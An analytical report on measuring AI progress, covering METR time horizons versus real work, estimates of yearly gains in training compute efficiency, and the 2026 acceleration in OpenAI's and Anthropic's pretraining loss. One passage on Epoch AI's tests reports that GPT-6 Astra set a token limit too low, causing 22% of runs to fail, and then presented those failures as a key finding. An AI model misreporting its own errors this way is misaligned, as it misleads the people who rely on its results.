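The ECI may also overstate how well a model writes software. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but only 164 on software engineering. GPT-5 scores 150 and has a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's is about 40 hours, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly 4.6 ECI points. Using the software score, which is two points lower, would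 therefore shorten the predicted horizon by about a quarter, and a ratio of 33 would fall to 24.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's comparison. Anthropic has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot check this. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on Epoch AI's software index, three points above GPT-6 Astra. By the same conversion, Fable's horizon would be about 1.6 times as long as Astra's, which is far too little to close the gap.

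Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. METR repairs or removes tasks it finds broken, but researchers at a company may ask for an experiment that cannot work, leave out essential information or change their minds halfway through. No worker would complete such tasks, so if they made up more than 20% of the total, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 54% and 41% of the possible ones in the two bands. Refitting the curve raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 33, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5. This would roughly halve Naam's ratio for OpenAI.

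Task selection could bias the result in either direction. Researchers who know what agents are good at may give them mainly those tasks, which raises the success rate. They may also do quick jobs themselves, or give agents difficult work because little is lost if an attempt fails. A company's mix of tasks also changes with its staff's habits, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks.

Together these corrections could plausibly reduce the factor of 33 to around ten. Even then, as Naam warns, a benchmark horizon should not be used to directly estimate the length of job a company can delegate at 80% reliability.

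### Whole projects judged by professional standards

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work. In an early test, its researcher Anson Ho gave models tasks from his job, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders used the same criteria they would apply to an employee.

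The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of these results if an employee had submitted them, so the score doesn't measure the share of the work the models could do. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, even though it had plenty of examples to follow.

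A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though their ECI scores are nearly equal. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ considerably at work, which is another reason to be careful with conversions like Naam's.

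A strict pass mark can also hide progress until a model clears it. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Counting only completed tasks would have shown no progress on charts until models reached that level.

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. It uses real projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the test covered 240 projects in 23 fields, and 46% of the failures were below professional standard and another 36% were incomplete or malformed.

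Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported scores of 41.3% for the model at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fell short of a professional's standard on most projects, but the share meeting that standard had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

### Do agents make developers faster?

Agents that can't finish a job alone can still save time for someone who supervises them, but passing many benchmark tasks doesn't guarantee that they will. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. This surprised METR because leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. Code that passes tests but needs reworking may be part of the reason.

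METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models probably speed developers up, but that the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. This left the tasks where AI helped least, so the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one.

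Many developers also now run several agents at once. If a developer spends an hour checking on three agents working on separate tasks, each task takes an hour by the clock but only about 20 minutes of the developer's time. A trial that compares completion times would miss most of this benefit. METR is looking at alternatives, including automatically analyzing transcripts from coding agents.

The change from a slowdown to a probable speedup happened while METR's horizons were growing quickly. The two trials don't provide a growth rate to compare with the horizon trend, because the first gave a single number and the later one gave a biased estimate.

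### Is growth slower in real work?

The evidence that agents have shorter horizons in real work is much stronger than the evidence that those horizons grow more slowly. The share of agents' code changes that maintainers approved rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and among models that set a new record on release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In its original paper, METR found that agents had improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks in its suite.

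Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. In the fitted curves above, the 80% horizon also grows slowly over a longer period, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. But the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours over the same period, doubling every five months. Agents improved so much on the longer tasks that the curve became shallower, which held the 80% horizon down.

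That flattening may not be real. With only two bands for each month, small errors in the success rates can change the slope considerably. If the slope was about 0.83 in both months, then both horizons doubled every 3.5 months, almost exactly the pace in METR's November update. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would show whether the slope changed, because a constant slope and a flatter one predict very different results there.

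A changing mix of tasks adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI reports that its researchers now give agents more complex work. If a three-hour task in October was harder than a three-hour task in March, the success rates understate the improvement. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would make the success rates overstate it.

The Remote Labor Index suggests fast growth. The rise from 2.5% to 21% multiplies the odds of success by about ten. On METR's curve with b = 1, that is 3.4 doublings of the horizon in 13 months, or one every 3.9 months. Fable 5.2's 41.3% would imply one every 2.7 months. These rates are imprecise because the starting figure represents only six projects out of 240, and developers may have trained their models more on freelance-style work once the index existed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on benchmarks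 does not extend to paid work.

Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings. If task length in real work also doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach a given length in real work about 18 months after METR's chart indicates.

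## How much less computing does it take each year to train an equally able model?

By most published estimates, training an equally able model takes 1.6 to 10 times less compute each year. After two years, a developer would still need about 40% of the original compute at the low estimate and 1% at the high one. The range is wide mainly because researchers hold different things fixed, and because some improvements only help in very large training runs.

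### How a yearly gain enters a scaling law

Larger models predict text better, and so do models trained on more text, but each further increase helps less. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues described this pattern with a scaling law, a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's finite size, and the third is the error from finite data. The constants come from fitting the formula to training runs.

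*Algorithmic progress in language models* adds better methods by assuming that every parameter and every token becomes more effective over time. After t years, N parameters do the work of N × e^(nt) parameters in the starting year, and D tokens do the work of D × e^(dt):

L = E + A/(N × e^(nt))^α + B/(D × e^(dt))^β

A developer who wants only the old loss can therefore divide the model size by e^(nt) and the data by e^(dt). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND, and the amount needed falls to

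C(t) = C(0) × e^(−(n + d)t)

The compute needed to train an equally able model halves every ln 2 ÷ (n + d) years, where n and d are the continuous annual rates at which the necessary model size and the necessary data shrink. If model size and data each halve every 16 months, compute halves every 8 months.

If the compute needed halves every 8 months, it halves three times in two years, falling to an eighth (12.5%) of the original. A result that once took 10²⁵ operations would then take 1.25 × 10²⁴.

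### Estimates from published models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* instead fitted a scaling law and estimated a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

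For language, *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave the 8.4-month halving time mentioned earlier. At that rate, training an equally able model two years later would take 14% of the original compute, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 31%.

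Versions in which better methods change the exponents α and β predicted the left-out models almost as well. The data therefore could not rule out that new methods help large models more than small ones.

Anson Ho, one of the study's lead researchers, has since described another weakness of the study in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay from February 2026. The study's formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but some are ahead of others. If the developers with the best methods also have the most compute, it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Ho cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the study's interval widens to between 1.5 and 64 times less compute per year.

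### Estimates from capability indices

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write a working program. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore hold a capability score fixed instead. They calculate the score from 179 models' results on 38 benchmarks, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and relate it to training compute F:

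score = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can divide the compute by e^(Δb/k) and get the same score.

The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9, reaching the same score takes about one-sixth of the compute it took a year earlier.

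Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have a large effect on the estimated rate. LLaMA 2 alone gives a rate of 4 times per year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20 times. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

A cruder method picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies this method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its headline figure, which means that the compute needed halves every two months, is an average over capability levels with subjective weights. Epoch AI lists a median gain of 16× per year for a 2025 analysis of this kind by Aaron Scher.

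Each line is based on only a few models, so a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 244 million in a year. Such lines also measure how much compute a follower needs to match a level that someone else has already reached. That amount may fall much faster than the compute needed to reach a new level.

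### Gains that appear only at large scale

The studies so far analyze existing models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments in which they trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the innovations tested, including newer activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalization methods and optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters), individually reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, but a small model with all the changes was 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network used as a baseline. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements not tested here brings the total to about 76 times, whereas *Algorithmic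 progress in language models* had implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

Much of the missing gain may come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The baseline was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time. Since 2017, developers have largely replaced LSTMs with Transformers, which can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at several sizes and subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

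The pattern follows from two scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the removable loss of an LSTM falls as a × C^(−p) and that of a Transformer as b × C^(−q), with q larger than p. Let f be the factor by which the Transformer reduces the compute needed. Setting the two losses equal gives

b × (C/f)^(−q) = a × C^(−p)

f = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If the exponents p and q were equal, f would be the same at every scale. If p is three quarters of q, f grows as C^0.25, so each 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the saving ten times larger, even if no one invents anything new.

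At the scale of 2023, about 10²² operations, the extrapolated gain since 2012 is 3,360 times:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 times |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |

This is 2.1 times per year. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period may be as little as 20 times. That is less than hardware would improve in a decade under Moore's law, where doubling every two years gives 32 times. A university group and a leading company can therefore progress at very different rates using the same published ideas.

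The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers that differ only in how much compute is used to train them. Each uses a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of this series appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice the baseline when measured against ordinary Transformers. A measured efficiency trend can therefore continue as long as compute budgets grow, even if nobody improves the methods.

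The extrapolation is the study's weak part. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers had to extend the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond their data. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930 times, more than twice the revised figure. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The finding that gains depend on scale is more reliable than any particular total.

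### Better data or better algorithms?

"Algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name for what these studies measure. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of it comes from better training text. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, citing new attention designs and Muon, a new optimizer. The recent success of reinforcement learning also depended partly on data, because models first had to be good enough to solve some tasks by chance.

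Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text collection, then trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections range from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

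Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over the six years. This is much less than the factor of 44 that would result if the two savings multiplied, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also showed that separate savings do not simply multiply.

The split may be different in large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so it benefits a lot from strict filtering. A frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering would leave it repeating the same pages dozens of times. Many improvements in model design also make huge training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. The result also depends on the benchmarks used. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and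 computer code, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English web text.

Gundlach offers a different reading in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). The researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model on fewer than 30 billion tokens that matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. The original probably took about 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained on a small dataset many times over, while Karpathy used a larger one once. Part of the saving therefore came from using data better, and Gundlach suspects that higher data quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, accounts for a 2- to 4-fold gain.

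### The NanoGPT speedrun

Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a leading model, but they can see how much went into each record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model in the least time. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed collection of web text reaches 3.28. Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

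METR (2026) reviewed the 77 NanoGPT speedrun records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, and halved every 4.4 months on average, but the pace was very uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was already near 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July. From January 2025 to March 2026, the halving time was about 13 months.

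Contestants made most of the rapid early gains by starting from a plain version of GPT-2 and adding techniques that other researchers had already published. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to imported ideas, a 3-fold speedup to adapted ideas and a 1.6-fold speedup to ideas invented for the contest. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

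Gundlach therefore treats the 31-fold gain as seven years of progress since GPT-2, or about 1.6 times per year. Almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, while using the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But Gundlach had AI models estimate the operation counts, and the contest's starting code was already well optimized for the hardware.

The cost of training GPT-2's largest version has fallen faster. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that it dropped from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, a factor of 600, or 2.5 times per year. Part of that drop comes from hardware, which Gundlach estimates improved about tenfold per dollar. That leaves a factor of 60 for everything else, or 1.8 times per year.

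AI agents now contribute to the contest too. By April 2026, four records had been credited jointly to a person and an agent. METR rated none of the ideas behind them as deep, though one agent found a bug that made the software ignore a setting, which people had missed for months. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

It is hard to judge an agent's inventiveness from such records because its training data may contain earlier contest code or papers with the winning ideas. Starting the agent from the latest record removes any advantage from having seen the earlier code, but not from having learned ideas from the papers.

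The record also lists only successes, which can take many attempts. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a related contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and training schedule. Two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 hours of chip time. The best agent reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990. The contest measures the computing needed to run the final recipe and excludes the computing used to find it.

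Finally, changes that help a tiny model may not help one a thousand times larger. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of them probably will not scale, but others do. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted Muon, which set the contest's third record. When contestants applied the accumulated changes to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller. That model is still far smaller than frontier models, and because the contest uses a fixed text collection, its results exclude any gain from better data.

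### Why the estimates disagree

The table puts the main estimates side by side. The last column assumes that the yearly rate holds for two years.

| Estimate | Period | What stays fixed | Compute reduction per year | Interval | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | image-recognition accuracy | 1.7 times | – | 34% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | loss | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 14% |
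| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | loss, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1 times | – | 23% |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | easy benchmarks, small scale | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | 41% |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 2019–2026 | loss and data, small scale | 1.6 times | – | 39% |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | capability index | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 3% |
| MIRI | recent models | capability index, cheapest model | 60 times | – | 0.03% |

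Studies that hold loss fixed estimate that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 a year, with the higher rates at larger scale. Estimates based on capability indices are much higher. Developers choose training data with particular skills in mind, which can raise benchmark scores far more than it improves the prediction of ordinary text. Some of this gain is real progress for users, but an index overstates that progress if developers tune models to the benchmarks themselves.

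Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, also inflates some estimates. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the earlier model. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, but developers do not always disclose the practice. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, so it helps developers less when they try to surpass the best current model.

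The "densing law" describes growth in capability per parameter, not per unit of training compute. In 2024, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University defined a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, divided by the number it has. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three months. A model with half the parameters takes less compute to run, but not necessarily less to train. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training text uses about the same amount of compute.

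Agreement between estimates can therefore be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months. One is the 8-month estimate for training at a fixed loss, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the prices users pay for open models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) averages four estimates to get about 2.5 times per year, but gives prices half the weight because the paper is mainly about the cost of running models.

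None of the designs fully covers the training that follows pretraining. Early reasoning models matched ordinary models with about ten times the pretraining compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but developers publish too little about the compute used at this stage to estimate a yearly rate. Ho's best guess for all training combined, which is a judgment rather than a measurement, is a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho notes that a tenfold yearly gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold gain, which the visible differences between their algorithms hardly explain.

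The best-supported estimate is that, at large scale, the compute needed to pretrain a model to a fixed loss falls by a factor of two to three each year. Ho thinks efficiency may have improved faster since developers began to rely more on training after pretraining, but public data are too sparse to confirm this.

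## What do the laboratories' own training records show?

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Both records come from inside the companies, whereas most estimates of compute efficiency rely on published models or small experiments. However, the companies plot loss against time, which doesn't measure compute efficiency because loss can fall from larger training runs as well as from better methods.

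### What pretraining loss captures

To calculate the loss, researchers give a model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 90% and 20%, the three values would be 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61, and the loss would be 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

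In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that this number is central to understanding progress in AI. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because giving the most likely continuations the shortest codes makes a file smaller. Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways to use the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data.

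Developers measure the loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what later training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On METR's tasks, the 50% time horizon rose more than tenfold with almost no change in loss, from less than 10 minutes for GPT-4o to about 2 hours for o3.

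The loss can also make a model look worse than it is. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to real text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

### The break in OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Two days later, METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

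A fall of 0.022 in the loss means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by 2%, and a fall of 0.156 means a rise of 17%. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

The old rate was low because OpenAI's base models had hardly improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3, and the internal model is further ahead of GPT-6.2.

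With 13 models, the size of the break depends heavily on how one fits the trend lines, though even the lowest estimate would be a large speedup. The Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR puts the speedup at between four and ten times, depending on the fit.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

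In a scaling law, the removable part of the loss, R, shrinks as effective compute C grows:

R = k × C^(−p)

If effective compute is multiplied by the same factor g every year, R falls by the same percentage every year. The fall in absolute terms is roughly

yearly fall ≈ p × ln g × R

As R shrinks, it falls by less each year. If R starts at 0.50 and shrinks by 10% a year, it falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and 0.041 in the third. Steady exponential growth in effective compute therefore produces a gradually flattening line on a chart of loss against time, but OpenAI's line became steeper.

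By the same formula, ln g would have to become 7.1 times as large if p has not changed, because R is the same just before and just after the break. This means that g, the yearly growth factor of effective compute, would have to be raised to the power of 7.1.

| Growth in effective compute before the break | Growth needed after it | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 18 times a year | 9 times |
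| 2 times a year | 137 times a year | 40 times |
| 3 times a year | 2,440 times a year | 350 times |

No known trend in chips or methods comes close to the value in the last row. The break is much easier to explain if the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models grew unusually slowly before 2026. Alternatively, new methods may have changed the exponent p, so that each increase in compute now reduces the loss by more.

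### What could have caused the break

At least five explanations are possible, and several could be true at once. The most useful evidence would be the loss that OpenAI's old and new methods reach with the same amount of compute.

| Explanation | Loss at a fixed amount of training compute | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | drops sharply in 2026 | small test runs with the new methods need far less compute to reach an old loss |
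| Larger training runs | stays on the old curve | training compute grew enough to account for the whole fall |
| Delayed research applied all at once | drops sharply, then improves slowly again | research logs date most of the improvements to 2024 and 2025 |
| Research by AI agents | keeps dropping quickly | most of the improvements date from 2026, and agents had a large part in them |
| A measurement artefact | shows no unusual drop on other text | the break disappears on a larger and more varied test set |

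Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the first two explanations. Without such a chart, a tenfold larger training run looks the same as a tenfold gain in efficiency. If the new models lie on the old models' curve, OpenAI just trained them with more compute, and if they lie below it, the methods improved.

Some evidence suggests that model size matters. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from the steep part of the record. OpenAI had therefore reached that loss about a year earlier by training a larger model. Part of the fall in early 2026 only brought OpenAI's main line of models back to the loss GPT-4.5 had reached, though GPT-6.2's loss was well below that.

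#### Two years of research at once

gw (2026), a LessWrong user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events largely explain the break. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. Its researchers meanwhile kept finding improvements but had no successful large run in which to use them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model dates from around March 2026, within about a month of METR's breakpoint.

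OpenAI then had what gw calls a compute overhang, meaning more computing capacity than its earlier base models had used. Once pretraining worked again, the company could scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time for another large run, or for several if they overlapped.

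The numbers are compatible with this account. Large-scale pretraining methods become roughly two to three times as efficient each year, so two years of unused improvements would make pretraining 4 to 9 times as efficient. If OpenAI also used five times as much compute (an illustrative figure), effective compute would rise 20- to 45-fold. The middle row of the table above requires 40-fold growth over nine months.

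If gw is right, the rate of 0.156 a year is temporary. Spreading the whole fall evenly from the end of 2022 to November 2026 gives about 0.05 a year, which is twice METR's old rate and a third of its new one. A reasonable forecast would then be closer to 0.05 than to 0.156 once OpenAI has used up the backlog. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its report.

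#### Help from AI agents

AI agents could have produced some of the improvements, but the timing makes it unlikely that they caused the break. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only an estimated 23% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. OpenAI must have developed the methods behind the first of the improved models before then, when its agents were even weaker.

Agents may have contributed more to the later models, since their success rate on those tasks had doubled by October. In its September report, OpenAI found that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and thought agents were meaningfully accelerating research. It also expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity, because AI research has many other potential bottlenecks. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs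 in training algorithms, partly made by AI, could come as early as 2027.

If the fall continued at 0.156 a year through 2027, that would be evidence against a one-time backlog as the explanation, but it would not by itself show that agents were responsible, because OpenAI could also be adding compute at an unusual rate. Separating agents' contribution from the effect of added compute would require knowing who or what came up with each improvement, and when.

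#### Flaws in the measurement

Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but doubtful, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out test set is small. Although every model is tested on the same text, a small set is risky because it may happen to contain the kind of code that developers have recently added to their training data.

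A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the published figures. OpenAI used a tokenizer called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the figures correct for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's total loss on the file is 500, or 0.500 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 500, but its loss per token rises to 0.526. This apparent deterioration of 0.026 is larger than a year of progress at the old rate.

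An error of this kind would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making loss appear to fall more slowly before 2026 than it did. Adding 0.026 to the total fall in that period would raise the pre-2026 rate from 0.022 to about 0.030 a year and reduce the speedup from seven times to about five. The error could not explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

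Ord also objected to testing on code, because developers now emphasize it more in training. Ivanov's study provides some evidence on this. It measured the perplexity of open-weight base models (which anyone can download) on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the study's main result.

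That is reassuring about code in general but does not settle the question for OpenAI. Models can rank in almost the same order on code and on web text even if the newest ones have improved more on code than on web text. OpenAI's own codebase may also be unusual. If OpenAI published results for a large, varied set of recent text, outsiders could check whether the break is the same size there.

### Anthropic's curve

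On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR then added a note to its analysis, which Techkoll summarizes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

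This comparison fits gw's explanation well. A company whose pretraining had not stalled would have no backlog to release, so its curve should bend less. The explanation does not account for the smaller bend that Anthropic's curve still shows. Larger training runs, better methods or help from agents could each have affected both companies. The two companies measured loss on different test data, so their loss values cannot be compared with each other.

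Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models' scores on measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) while barely changing their loss. Kaplan concludes that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable.

The weakness matters because Pachocki had proposed using loss to slow AI development when necessary. Each company would commit not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic thinks a limit on pretraining could backfire in two ways. Companies would have more reason to push reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. In the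 second case, loss would stay level for a while and then drop abruptly, as with the backlog that gw describes at OpenAI.

### How much progress does loss miss?

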